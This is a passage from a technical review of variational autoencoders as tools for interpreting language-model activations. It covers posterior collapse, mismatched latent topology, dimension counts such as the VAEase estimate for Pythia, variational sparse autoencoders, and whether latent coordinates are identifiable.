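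The best evidence for the mechanism is a control that let the encoder represent correlations but kept the rest of the method the same. Rolínek and colleagues measured how far each decoder's directions were from perpendicular, with 0 meaning fully perpendicular. On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, a VAE with a tuned β scored 0.76. Allowing correlations raised the score to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder. The effect was only partial on photographs of clothing, where the ordinary VAE scored 1.36 and the control 2.02.

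For a nonlinear decoder, the right angles hold at each point separately, as lines of latitude and longitude cross at right angles all over a globe. The axes no longer have to follow the principal components of the whole data set. Perpendicular latent directions are still not evidence that a language model keeps certain features separate, because the diagonal encoder pushes towards perpendicular directions whatever the data.

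### Why dimensions go missing

An inactive dimension may reflect the data, the value of γ or a poor training run. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, distinguish five causes of posterior collapse, four of which can produce it at the optimum of the objective. The harmless one is that the VAE has more latent dimensions than are needed to model the data. Another is a γ fixed at too high a value. A third arises when the decoder can model the data without the code, which the Gaussian decoders used for activations cannot do. The fourth can affect decoders that output their own variance, like those that Raval and colleagues describe, because they can reach an infinite density on a single data point while describing all the others badly.

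γ can have a large effect on how many latent dimensions collapse. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits, and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 percent of the images. With the same images and architecture, 90 percent of the dimensions collapsed when γ was fixed at 10, 27 percent at γ = 1, 3 percent at γ = 0.1 and 0 percent at γ = 0.01.

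Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, compared six kinds of VAE on five image data sets and also described how a heavier KL weight suppresses the dimensions that carry the least information. The suppression did the most harm when the data had nearly as many independent factors as the VAE had latent dimensions.

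The fifth cause is that training stops at a poor solution although a better one exists. This is not a serious risk in the linear case if γ is learned. Lucas and colleagues showed that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the log-likelihood, and that learning γ normally turns the collapsed solutions into saddle points, which training can escape.

Deep VAEs are less predictable. Lucas and colleagues also trained VAEs with 500 latent dimensions on photographs of faces and let them learn γ from different starting values. Runs that started at γ = 1 and at γ = 0.3 both ended near 0.09, but on average 55 percent of the dimensions collapsed in the first group and 8 percent in the second. The first group's average ELBO was higher, by less than 1 percent. Because both groups used the same images and ended with almost the same γ, the difference in collapse must come from the path that training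 took.

Dai, Wang and Wipf proved that even an arbitrarily small nonlinearity in the decoder can let training settle at a solution in which the code carries no information. This happens in their example with only two data points, even though a perfect reconstruction exists.

They argue that the KL term is often not to blame when latent dimensions switch off. When they trained plain autoencoders, which have no KL term, on small images of clothing, reconstruction error fell as they added layers, then rose again, even though the deeper networks could have matched the shallower ones. A VAE built from the same layers would reconstruct at least as badly. Poor reconstruction raises the best value of γ, and a higher γ switches off more dimensions. If they are right, a VAE with only a few layers should be less likely to lose dimensions this way.

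Raising the KL weight gradually is only a partial remedy. When Lucas and colleagues did this with γ fixed, fewer dimensions were inactive early on, but the dimensions collapsed again as the weight rose to its full value. The improvement lasted only when the VAE also learned γ.

Refitting can help separate these causes. If a missing dimension returns at a lower γ, the threshold probably removed it. If the number of active dimensions varies between random starts at the same γ, optimisation is at least partly responsible. Training can also produce too many dimensions, which complicates any attempt to count them. In *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2022) found that nonlinear VAEs often learn a surface with more dimensions than the data have.

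### A hoop in a round cloud

A Gaussian prior covers the whole latent space without holes or gaps. Activations that form a loop or separate clusters don't have this structure, and the effects of this mismatch depend on the number of latent dimensions.

A VAE with one latent number has to cut the hoop somewhere, as any single coordinate must. Neighbouring activations on either side of the cut end up far apart in the latent space, but that distance is an artefact of the cut. *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (Davidson, Falorsi and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that no continuous and invertible map can take a whole closed manifold into a latent space that has no more dimensions than the manifold.

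A second latent number leaves room for a closed loop, but the prior is densest in the middle, where the hoop has no points. The linear solution shows how much this matters. A hoop of radius r has variance r²/2 in each of its two directions, so the encoded means form a circle of radius

√2 · √(1 − 2γ/r²)

The radius of this circle never exceeds 1.41, however large the hoop. About 63 percent of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies within that distance of the centre, so when γ is small, most codes drawn from the prior would decode into the empty space inside the hoop. The circle shrinks to a single point when γ reaches r²/2, which for a hoop of radius 1 happens at β = 1.

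A nonlinear decoder can reduce the problem but can't remove it. If a closed loop of codes decodes to one full turn of the hoop, the codes inside the loop have to decode to a surface that fills the hoop, because the decoder is continuous. At best, the decoder's output can change quickly across the empty region, so that few codes decode to points there.

Davidson and colleagues tested this with data generated from a circle and models with two latent dimensions. A plain autoencoder mostly recovered the circle. In a VAE with a Gaussian prior, the codes crowded around the origin, and lowering the weight of the KL term greatly reduced the crowding. At least in this case, a researcher who looked only at the VAE's latent space could have missed the circle.

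The KL term also pulls the centres of separate clusters towards the origin. With two clusters and one latent dimension, a decoder could map every negative code to one cluster and every positive code to the other. This would reproduce both clusters almost perfectly, but the gap between them would take up almost no room in the latent space and would appear only as a sudden jump in the decoder's output near zero.

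Seven weekday clusters could occupy seven wedges that meet at the centre of a two-dimensional latent space, so a plot of the codes might show one continuous disc. Moving a code from the Monday wedge to the Tuesday wedge would produce a smooth series of decoded activations. The smoothness comes from the decoder, and the language model may never compute anything like the activations in between.

When the number of dimensions k is large, nearly all of a standard Gaussian's mass lies in a thin shell about √k from the origin. With 100 active dimensions, typical codes are about 10 units from the origin, give or take 0.7. One should therefore expect codes at a nearly constant distance from the origin for any data, and finding them doesn't show that the activations lie on a sphere.

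The midpoint between two unrelated codes is only about 7 units from the origin, a distance at which the prior has almost no mass and the decoder has had little training.

*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) attributes problems with interpolation to the standard Gaussian prior, which treats the latent space as flat even when the data are not.

### Choosing the shape in advance

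One remedy is to give the latent space the same topology as the data. Davidson and colleagues replace the Gaussian prior with a uniform distribution on a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere. The encoder outputs a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with a mean direction and a concentration κ. The KL term depends on κ but not on the mean direction, so it doesn't pull codes towards any particular point. On the circular data, this VAE recovered the circle almost perfectly.

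Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, apply the idea to recordings from brain cells and add the torus, the product of two circles. They first determine the topology, for instance with persistent homology, which detects holes that persist over a wide range of distances. They then fix the latent space to the matching shape and train the VAE to learn how that shape bends in the space of recordings. On artificially distorted circles with realistic noise, their curvature estimates were off by 0.5 to 5 percent.

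Choosing the topology of the latent space in advance makes its most interesting property an assumption. For recordings from rats on a circular track, Acosta and colleagues chose a circle because they expected the cells to encode the animal's position. They also trained the latent angles to match the position recorded by a camera. The fitted curve can therefore show how the loop bends, but it isn't evidence that the loop exists.

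A VAE with a circular latent space would produce a closed curve from almost any activations. If it were fitted to activations for character counts from 1 to 150, the curve would have to connect 150 back to 1 through a stretch that contains no activations. The uniform prior would also push the codes to spread around the whole circle, which would narrow the gaps between clusters, as a Gaussian prior does.

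Testing for the topology first only partly helps. Persistent homology run on seven tight clusters around a circle would find seven pieces at short distances and one loop at longer distances, and the researcher would still have to decide which to model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right shape will often be difficult for real data. Rescaling activations to length 1 doesn't determine which shape to model either, because it places them on a sphere with thousands of dimensions, and any structure within that sphere could have a quite different shape.

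Davidson and colleagues also warn that spherical latent spaces can become unstable above about 20 dimensions, where the surface area of the unit sphere becomes very small. In *Increasing Expressivity of a Hyperspherical VAE*, Davidson, Tomczak and Gavves (2019) add that a single concentration κ has to describe the encoder's uncertainty in every direction. The encoder therefore can't be precise in one dimension and vague in another, as a Gaussian encoder can. They instead use a product of several smaller spheres, which gave better results on images but requires the researcher to choose more shapes in advance.

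With the standard Gaussian prior and a diagonal encoder, the objective accounts for the following features without any help from the structure of the activations:

| Feature of the latent space | What the objective alone would produce |
|---|---|
| Round cloud | Codes from a well-fitted VAE follow the prior, whether the data form a hoop, a sheet or clusters. With many active dimensions, they lie in a shell of radius about √k. |
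| Equal spread | In the linear case, encoded means have variance 1 − γ/λ, which is close to 1 for every component with a variance λ far above γ. |
| Axis directions | The axes follow the principal components if the decoder is linear. If it is nonlinear, they tend to cross at right angles at each point. |
| Missing dimensions | In the linear case, components with variance below γ disappear, whether or not the network uses them. In deep VAEs, poor optimisation can remove others. |
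| Smooth interpolation | The decoder is continuous and the prior has no gaps, so a path between any two codes gives a smooth series of decoded points, including points where no activations occur. |

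## Can a variational autoencoder tell how many dimensions the activations have?

A VAE can count dimensions because it switches off unneeded ones. On synthetic data, where researchers know the true number, the count is sometimes exact but often too high. Nobody knows the true number for a language model's activations, and the counts so far depend heavily on the decoder and on whether every activation has to use the same latent dimensions.

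### Counting by noise

In an inactive dimension, the encoder variance is 1 and the decoder receives pure noise, so training sets the decoder's weights on that input to zero. In an active dimension, the encoder variance is small, because noise there would spoil the reconstruction. The number of active dimensions is therefore the number of encoder variances close to zero, or the number of nonzero columns in the decoder's first weight matrix, which has one column per latent dimension.

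To see why the count should be right, suppose that the data fill an r-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, without noise, and that the VAE learns γ. As the reconstruction improves, γ falls towards zero. Up to a constant, the reconstruction term is then (D/2) ln γ, and each active dimension adds a KL cost of about ½ ln(1/γ). With r active dimensions, the loss is roughly

½ (D − r) ln γ

The loss is lowest with exactly r active dimensions. One more would raise it by ½ ln(1/γ), which is 2.3 nats at γ = 0.01 and 4.6 nats at γ = 0.0001. With one too few, a smooth decoder can't reconstruct the data exactly, and the remaining error divided by γ grows without limit as γ shrinks.

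Dai and colleagues found that unneeded decoder columns shrink all the way to zero because of the encoder's noise. The KL term's penalty on the square of each mean doesn't explain this by itself, since squared penalties usually leave many small values. Once the encoder variance has its best value, a decoder column of length s adds ½ ln(1 + s²/γ) to the loss. At γ = 0.01, one column of length 1 adds 2.3 nats. Two parallel columns that share the same variation equally produce the same distribution of data but add 3.9 nats, so the loss is lower when one column carries all the variation and the other is zero.

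With real activations, γ does not fall to zero, because some variation always remains unexplained. The count then includes only the dimensions that vary enough that, at that γ, encoding them improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL penalty.

### Twenty dimensions out of thirty

Dai and colleagues tested the count on data generated from a known number of variables. For each point, they drew 20 independent Gaussian numbers and passed them through a randomly initialised network with two hidden layers to get 400 coordinates. They trained VAEs with 30 latent dimensions on these points and counted a decoder column as zero if its length was under 5 percent of the longest column's. They repeated each setting ten times.

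The result depended mainly on the depth of the decoder:

| Hidden layers in the decoder | Average count (true value 20) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 20.4 to 21.1 |
| 2 | 20.0, or 21.0 if the encoder had no hidden layer |
| 3 | 20.0 |

A decoder without hidden layers is linear, so it can only produce flat surfaces. The data lie on a curved 20-dimensional surface that spans many more than 20 linear dimensions, and the VAE used all 30 latent dimensions to cover as much of it as possible. PCA overcounts the dimensions of curved data for the same reason. This matters for language models because most dictionary methods for activations, including the standard SAE, have a linear decoder.

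The test favoured the VAE because the data came from a Gaussian source and a network much like the VAE's own decoder, so the VAE could match them exactly. Dai and colleagues also trained VAEs with between 3 and 40 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits. The number of dimensions the VAEs used levelled off near 15, while a plain autoencoder used every dimension available. A stable count is encouraging, but no one knows the true dimension of the digits.

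Corrupted data can make the count too low. In another experiment, the team replaced some coordinates of points on a 10-dimensional surface with random values, and gave the VAE exactly 10 latent dimensions. All 10 stayed active until the share of corrupted coordinates passed 30 percent. Above that, some encoder variances moved towards 1, and the VAE fitted a surface with fewer dimensions.

### Surfaces that are too large

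Koehler and colleagues examined a weakness in the formula ½ (D − r) ln γ. If the VAE learns a surface with r + 1 dimensions that contains the true one, the loss still falls without limit as γ shrinks, only more slowly. At any given small γ, the true surface gives a lower loss, but a training run that has settled on the larger one can keep lowering its loss indefinitely.

For linear VAEs, Koehler and colleagues proved that training itself removes the excess. Take a direction in which the data do not vary. The decoder gains nothing by producing output in that direction, and any encoder noise that reaches it adds error. Gradient descent therefore keeps shrinking the corresponding decoder weights, and they decay exponentially as long as the other weights and γ stay bounded. (The proof uses continuous-time gradient descent and assumes that the encoder variances always have their best values.)

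Their experiments agreed. They trained linear VAEs with 20 latent dimensions on data with 3, 6, 9 or 12 dimensions, and the decoder's output covered the right number of directions in every run. The number of near-zero encoder variances was sometimes higher, averaging 3.7 in one setting where the true dimension was 3, so the two ways of counting can disagree even here. The VAEs also got the spread of the data wrong. In one six-dimensional example, the largest variance in the data was 16.4, and the VAE learned 7.85.

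Nonlinear VAEs did worse. Koehler and colleagues used two kinds of data, both padded with coordinates that were always zero. One was a sphere. In the other, r coordinates were independent Gaussian numbers and one further coordinate was a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of a weighted sum of them. They later repeated the experiments with a lower limit on γ, at about 0.018:

| Data | True dimension | Count with γ unrestricted | Count with a lower limit on γ |
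|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 |
| Sigmoid | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 3, 3.6, 6, 6.3, 7.3, 8 | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 |

The paired entries for each true dimension differ in the amount of padding in the data and the latent size of the VAE. With γ unrestricted, the count was too high in ten of the eleven settings.

For the sphere, topology explains most of the excess. A sphere, like a hoop, needs one more latent dimension than its intrinsic dimension to be represented without a cut. With the limit on γ, every count for the sphere was exactly one above the true dimension, the lowest value topology allows. A VAE counts the coordinates needed to cover the whole shape at once, and for closed shapes this number is larger than the intrinsic dimension.

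That explanation doesn't apply to the sigmoid data, because their r Gaussian coordinates determine everything else. But a VAE can still treat the S-shaped coordinate as independent of the others. In one run shown by Koehler and colleagues, the true dimension was 7 and the reconstruction error was only about 0.001, yet the decoder generated a Gaussian cloud with no trace of the S-curve. Reconstruction error can't reveal this mistake, since a surface that contains the true one also contains all the data.

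Koehler and colleagues conclude that Dai and colleagues' success on their data does not extend to other natural cases. The limit on γ corrected the sigmoid counts, but it helps only if its value suits the data. When they lowered the limit to about 0.0003, the generated points again resembled those from unrestricted training.

### One set of dimensions for every activation

All of these experiments used a single surface. A language model's activations could lie on several, with numbers on one and place names on another, and each might need different latent dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard VAE has trouble with such data.

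A linear decoder stretches a given latent dimension by the same factor s everywhere, so the best encoder variance, γ/(γ + s²), is the same for every activation. A dimension that is active for numbers must therefore also be active for place names, even if it carries no useful information about them. If the encoder filled it with noise from the prior only for place names, the decoder would add that noise to their reconstructions.

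An SAE avoids this problem because its inactive dimensions are exactly zero, so the decoder can keep nonzero weights for every dimension while a different few are active for each input. But if training penalises the size of the latent values, an SAE can lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking all the values and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate. SAEs therefore need an additional constraint on the decoder, or a rule that keeps only the k largest values. A VAE doesn't benefit from this rescaling because larger decoder weights would also amplify the noise.

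A nonlinear decoder could in principle overcome the VAE's limitation if a few permanently active dimensions encoded which of the others to use for the current input. Lu and colleagues argue that this requires a much more complex decoder. But with enough capacity, a VAE can reconstruct any finite training set perfectly through a single active dimension, by threading one long curve through all the points. The number of active dimensions can therefore be too high if the decoder is too simple and too low if it is too flexible.

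### Silencing the inactive dimensions

Lu and colleagues propose a small change, which they call VAEase. The decoder no longer receives the code z but

z̃ = (1 − σ(x)) ⊙ z

where σ(x) is the list of standard deviations from the encoder and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In an inactive dimension, σ is 1 and the decoder receives zero. In an active one, σ is close to 0 and the code passes through almost unchanged. The noise that reaches the decoder in each dimension has variance σ²(1 − σ)², which vanishes at both ends. Each dimension can therefore switch on for some activations and off for others, while its decoder weights stay in place.

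Simply giving the decoder σ as an additional input would not work, because the encoder could then store information about the activation in σ, and the decoder could reconstruct it from σ without using z.

The change makes the decoder depend on σ(x), which the encoder computes from the activation to be reconstructed. As a result, one can no longer draw a code from the prior and decode it, and the loss is no longer a lower bound on log p(x). VAEase therefore lacks the density that could, in principle, show whether there are gaps between clusters of activations. Lu and colleagues state that generating data was not their aim.

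They prove that, as γ goes to zero, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data perfectly and use the right number of active dimensions on each surface, except on a vanishing share of the data. They also prove that a standard VAE can't always do this. In their counterexample, the model has one latent dimension and the data lie on a line, with a share of the data concentrated at a single point. The latent dimension should be inactive at that point, so the decoder would have to turn pure noise into the point. But the decoder also has to spread the same latent dimension along the line, and a decoder of limited steepness can't do both.

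The theorem about VAEase has conditions that matter for activations:

- One must be able to flatten each surface smoothly onto ordinary flat space of the same dimension. This excludes hoops and spheres, the shapes on which VAEs must overcount.
- At most one of the surfaces may be a single point, so seven weekdays at seven separate points would not qualify.
- The latent space needs at least as many dimensions as all the surfaces have together.
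- The result describes the best possible solutions and does not guarantee that training finds them.

The synthetic experiments suggest that training can come close. Lu and colleagues placed 500,000 points on three 4-dimensional flat subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, and also generated four curved surfaces, of dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10, in 100 dimensions. They compared VAEase with a VAE and three SAEs. One SAE penalises the absolute size of each latent value, another penalises the logarithm of that size, and the third keeps the k largest values. All five methods reconstructed the data almost perfectly.

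| Method | Three flat subspaces (true: 4, 4, 4) | Four curved surfaces (true: 5, 5, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| SAE, k largest | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| SAE, absolute-value penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

The VAE's count of 13 is close to 12, the sum of the three dimensions, as one would expect if it uses a single set of latent dimensions for all the data. On the curved surfaces, its counts varied a little and stayed well below the sum of 30, so the nonlinear decoder must have reused some dimensions. But the counts did not match the dimensions of the individual surfaces either.

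The SAE counts need careful interpretation because Lu and colleagues averaged the size of each latent value over a whole surface before dividing the dimensions into active and inactive. The SAE that keeps the k largest values had k = 4 on the flat subspaces, so it used only four dimensions for any one point. Its count reached 10 because it used different dimensions for different points on the same subspace. This is a failure if the aim is to measure the dimension of a surface, but it is how SAEs normally work.

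The team also tested the methods on images with a known maximum number of dimensions. They trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to turn 16 random numbers into handwritten digits, so its images can't have more than 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.93. Two methods based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, estimated 106 and 170. On real digits, VAEase used an average of 16.2 active dimensions and the standard VAE used 18.0. Other published estimates for the same digits range from 10 to over 100.

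If the active dimensions identify separate surfaces, they should also differ more between kinds of image than within one kind. For pictures of clothing, the sets of active dimensions for two images differed by 2.11 dimensions on average when the images showed different kinds of garment, and by 0.68 when they showed the same kind. For digits, the averages were only 0.49 and 0.31, so VAEase used nearly the same dimensions for every digit.

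### The count for Pythia

Lu and colleagues then applied the five methods to about 2.1 million activations, each with 512 coordinates, from a middle layer of a Pythia model. The model's input text came from books, academic papers and the web. Every method had 300 latent dimensions and a linear decoder.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, absolute-value penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
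| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE, k largest | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and used about a quarter as many dimensions as the VAE. It also did best on both measures for 200,000 text embeddings of Yelp reviews, with 16.7 active dimensions against 90.0 for the VAE. These results are good evidence that VAEase produces a compact code. The comparison with SAEs is more limited, because each SAE is reported at only one setting. The SAEs also had fewer latent dimensions than the activations have coordinates, while SAEs for language models usually have many more.

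The estimate of 22.5 doesn't establish the dimension of Pythia's activations. There is no known true value to check it against, and the theorem doesn't apply because the reconstruction error stayed far from zero. The theorem's condition on the latent size may not hold either. 300 latent dimensions have room for only about 13 separate surfaces of 22.5 dimensions each, which seems few for such varied text.

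The linear decoder is an even bigger obstacle because it builds each activation as a sum of fixed directions. The dimension count is then the number of directions in that sum, which can differ greatly from the intrinsic dimension of a curved surface. A VAE with a deep enough decoder could in principle describe the line-length curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku with one latent dimension, but no method with a linear decoder can.

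The VAE's count of 87.9 has a similar explanation. A VAE with a linear decoder finds principal components, so its count should roughly reflect the number of components with variance above γ. The encoder may have raised the count further. Lu and colleagues describe the encoder as one linear layer and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the ReLU acts on the latent means, a direction in which activations vary both ways may need two latent dimensions.

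The VAEase count is close to the 19 to 22 dimensions that Mabrok estimated at the peak in six other models. This is weak support, because nearest-neighbour estimates for the Pythia family were on the order of ten, and those methods measure local dimension regardless of curvature. The VAEase count and a nearest-neighbour estimate would agree only if the activations lay on nearly flat pieces.

Lu and colleagues did not examine what the active dimensions represent. They assume that a code with fewer active dimensions is easier to explain, and say that explaining the language model was well outside the scope of their work.

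### Adding a VAE's noise to a sparse autoencoder

Baker and Li (2025) did look at interpretability in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, and their results were discouraging. They added Gaussian noise and a KL term to an SAE, hoping that blurring each feature would push different features apart and make them easier to understand. The KL term alone did not make the code sparse, so they kept only the k largest latent values, with k between 64 and 512. They compared this variational SAE with an ordinary SAE that used the same rule, on activations from the first layer of Pythia-70M.

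The variational version was worse at preserving the language model's predictions, and it usually explained slightly less of the variance. Its most striking defect was that many of its features were dead, meaning they never became active. In one comparison, it had 1,227 live features, 82 percent fewer than the ordinary SAE's 6,970. (The text gives the dictionary size as 2,048, but the plots are labelled 8,192, and only the larger figure is consistent with 6,970 live features.) Baker and Li inspected individual features and found no large difference in interpretability between the two versions.

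The variational SAE did better than the ordinary SAE on two tests that switch features off. The first measures whether this can remove an unwanted association, such as gender in a classifier meant to detect professions. The variational SAE's best score was 0.21, against 0.05 for the ordinary SAE. The second measures whether switching off the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected, and the best scores were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.24. Baker and Li think these gains probably reflect the smaller number of live features rather than a better organised latent space. They conclude that variational methods are not a promising direction for SAEs.

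That conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because they fixed the encoder variance at 1 for all features and inputs. A VAE separates active dimensions from inactive ones by learning this variance. When the variance is fixed at 1, the KL term reduces to ½ Σ μⱼ², which penalizes large means, and a feature can be distinguished from the noise only if its mean is large.

A feature with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 is three standard deviations above zero and has a KL penalty of 4.5 nats. If the encoder could choose the variance, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of ⅓ would give the same separation with a penalty of only 1.15 nats. The fixed variance therefore makes the penalty on informative features much larger, and Baker and Li attribute the dead features to the KL term.

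The noise also interferes with choosing the k largest values. If all 8,192 means were zero, noise alone would push 256 features above about 1.86 on a typical input, so with k = 256, a feature needs a mean of roughly that size to have an even chance of being selected during training. The penalty applies to every feature, including those not selected.

VAEase, by contrast, learns a separate variance for each dimension and each input, and it removes the noise in inactive dimensions before it reaches the decoder. Because the methods differ, the two studies don't contradict each other, even though Lu and colleagues report a better code on Pythia and Baker and Li report a worse one. Their evaluations also differed. Lu and colleagues counted dimensions and measured reconstruction error, while Baker and Li tested features on benchmarks and read the text that activated them. Neither study tested whether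 the dimensions VAEase finds in a language model are easier to interpret than SAE features.

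## Do the latent coordinates mean the same thing after retraining?

Even when a VAE finds the right number of active dimensions, a second training run may arrange the same data differently within them. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model from scratch on measurements of gene activity in cells. Each run found similar clusters, but their positions and the average distances between cell types changed considerably. A biologist who relied on those positions and distances could have drawn quite different conclusions from different runs.

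Better training would not necessarily remove the problem. Two VAEs can fit the data equally well, even perfectly, and still disagree about the coordinates.

### The same data from twisted coordinates

A model is identifiable if no two different parameter settings give the same data distribution p(x). Few latent models meet this standard, so researchers usually require identifiability only up to some class of transformations. Probabilistic PCA, for example, is identifiable up to a rotation, which leaves the distances between codes unchanged.

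A flexible decoder allows many changes of latent coordinates besides rotations. One example, for a VAE with two latent dimensions and a standard Gaussian prior, is the twist T, which rotates each code about the origin by an angle of π(r − 1), where r is the code's distance from the origin. Codes at different distances therefore turn by different amounts.

The twisted codes still follow a standard Gaussian. Under a standard Gaussian, codes at any given distance r are equally likely to lie in every direction. The twist doesn't change r, and it turns all codes at the same r by the same angle, so every direction remains equally likely.

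To keep the data the same, replace the decoder f with

g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z))

which undoes the twist and then decodes as before. Since g(T(z)) = f(z), the new model produces the same activations with the same probabilities.

The distances between codes can change. The code (1, 0) has r = 1 and stays where it is. The code (2, 0) turns by π, or half a circle, and lands at (−2, 0), so the distance between the two grows from 1 to 3. A code at (−2, 0) moves to (2, 0), and its distance from (1, 0) shrinks from 3 to 1. Activations whose codes were close together can therefore end up far apart, and vice versa, without any change in the data.

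Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe the same construction for a uniform prior, following a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. (Independent component analysis is a method for recovering independent variables from mixtures of them.) A twist can be confined to a small ball anywhere in the latent space, and any number of twists can be combined.

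*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that no fixed prior makes the latent variables identifiable if the decoder can be any function. When the latent variables are independent, you can show this by converting each one to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotating the results, and converting back. The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of them.

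### Why the ELBO favours some coordinates

The twisted and untwisted models have the same p(x), but a VAE maximises the ELBO, which differs between them. The twist shears small regions of the latent space, so the latent coordinates become correlated given the activation. A diagonal encoder can't represent this correlation.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out the cost. When γ is small and the encoder is as good as its diagonal form allows,

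ELBO ≈ log p(x) − (Σⱼ ln sⱼ − ln V)

Again, sⱼ is the distance the decoded point moves per unit change in latent dimension j, and V is the factor by which the decoder enlarges a small latent volume. The penalty in brackets is zero if the decoded directions are perpendicular and positive otherwise. Rolínek and colleagues found this preference using an approximation, and Reizinger and colleagues later proved it for nonlinear decoders in the limit of small γ.

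If f is flat and stretches both latent dimensions equally, its penalty is zero. For g, the penalty averages ln(1 + π²r²/4) over all codes at distance r, and about 1.5 nats over the whole prior. Training should therefore favour the untwisted model.

Buchholz and colleagues consider decoders in which changing different latent coordinates always moves the output in perpendicular directions. They show that no gradual deformation in the interior of the latent space, such as a small twist, can preserve both these right angles and the distribution of the data. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such decoders are usually identifiable up to the order of the coordinates and a separate rescaling of each. One exception is data with rotational symmetry, where every rotation of the axes gives an equally good model.

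The preference still comes from the encoder, not from the data. Suppose the two independent variables a language model computes are the twisted coordinates. Its activations would have exactly the same distribution as before, so the VAE would again return the untwisted coordinates, which are not the variables the model computes.

Reizinger and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. Their VAEs recovered the true variables when changing different variables moved the generated data in perpendicular directions, and did worse when the team skewed those directions. On simple drawings, the best VAE's latent dimensions correlated at 0.93 to 0.996 with an object's position, size and colour. The team chose these factors partly because earlier work suggested that they roughly satisfy the perpendicularity condition. They left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which is ambiguous for symmetric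 objects.

The theory also assumes that γ is close to zero and that the data have no more coordinates than the latent space. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and the best γ for them may be well above zero.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes structural sparsity, which restricts which latent variables affect which data coordinates. This assumption seems a poor match for the residual stream, where SAE features are usually directions spread over many coordinates.

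### Twelve thousand trained models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of whether VAEs find meaningful coordinates in practice. A representation is disentangled if each latent dimension varies with a single underlying factor, such as an object's size or position in a picture.

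Locatello and colleagues first proved a general version of the twisting argument. For any prior with two or more independent latent variables, there are infinitely many ways to remix the variables so that each new one depends on all the old ones, while their joint distribution stays the same. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original variables from the remixed ones. They conclude that disentanglement is possible only with assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions.

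Locatello et al. (2019) trained six kinds of VAE on seven image data sets with known factors of variation, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, or 12,600 models in all. The choice of objective explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. Models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good settings because they had a better seed.

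Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO did not reliably predict the scores, so they could not be used to find the runs that happened to score well without labels. Settings that worked well on one data set were little help on others. When both the data set and the score changed, a transferred setting did at least as well as a random one in 54.9 percent of trials.

Most people who plot latent codes plot the means. Stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated across dimensions, but it made their means more correlated, except in one method that penalises such correlations directly.

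A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different ways of scoring disentanglement do not always agree. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that their VAEs succeeded because the factors in their data were roughly perpendicular, presumably unlike those in the larger study. That would reconcile the two results, but we can't check whether the same condition holds for activations, because we don't know their factors.

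### How an extra variable fixes the coordinates

Khemakhem and colleagues found a way to make the coordinates identifiable with a flexible decoder. Their method, iVAE, uses an additional observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The prior on the codes depends on u, but the decoder does not.

Suppose both latent variables have variance 1 in one group of activations, and variances 4 and 1 in a second group. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the first group unchanged, but in the second group it makes both variances 2.5 and gives the variables a correlation of magnitude 0.6. The model requires independent latent variables within each group, so it excludes the rotated axes. It excludes the twist for the same reason, since the twist would turn the second group's ellipse into a spiral.

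Whether the axes are determined depends on how the groups differ. If the groups are Gaussian clouds of the same round shape with different centres, rotating all the centres together gives an equally good model. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the axes are undetermined in this case. Seven round weekday clusters would be an example.

The main assumptions of their theorem are these:

- The decoder never maps two different codes to the same point.
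- The latent variables are independent once u is known, and each follows a distribution from a standard family, such as the Gaussian.
- With n latent variables and k adjustable parameters for each, u takes at least nk + 1 values, and the parameters vary across those values in sufficiently different ways.

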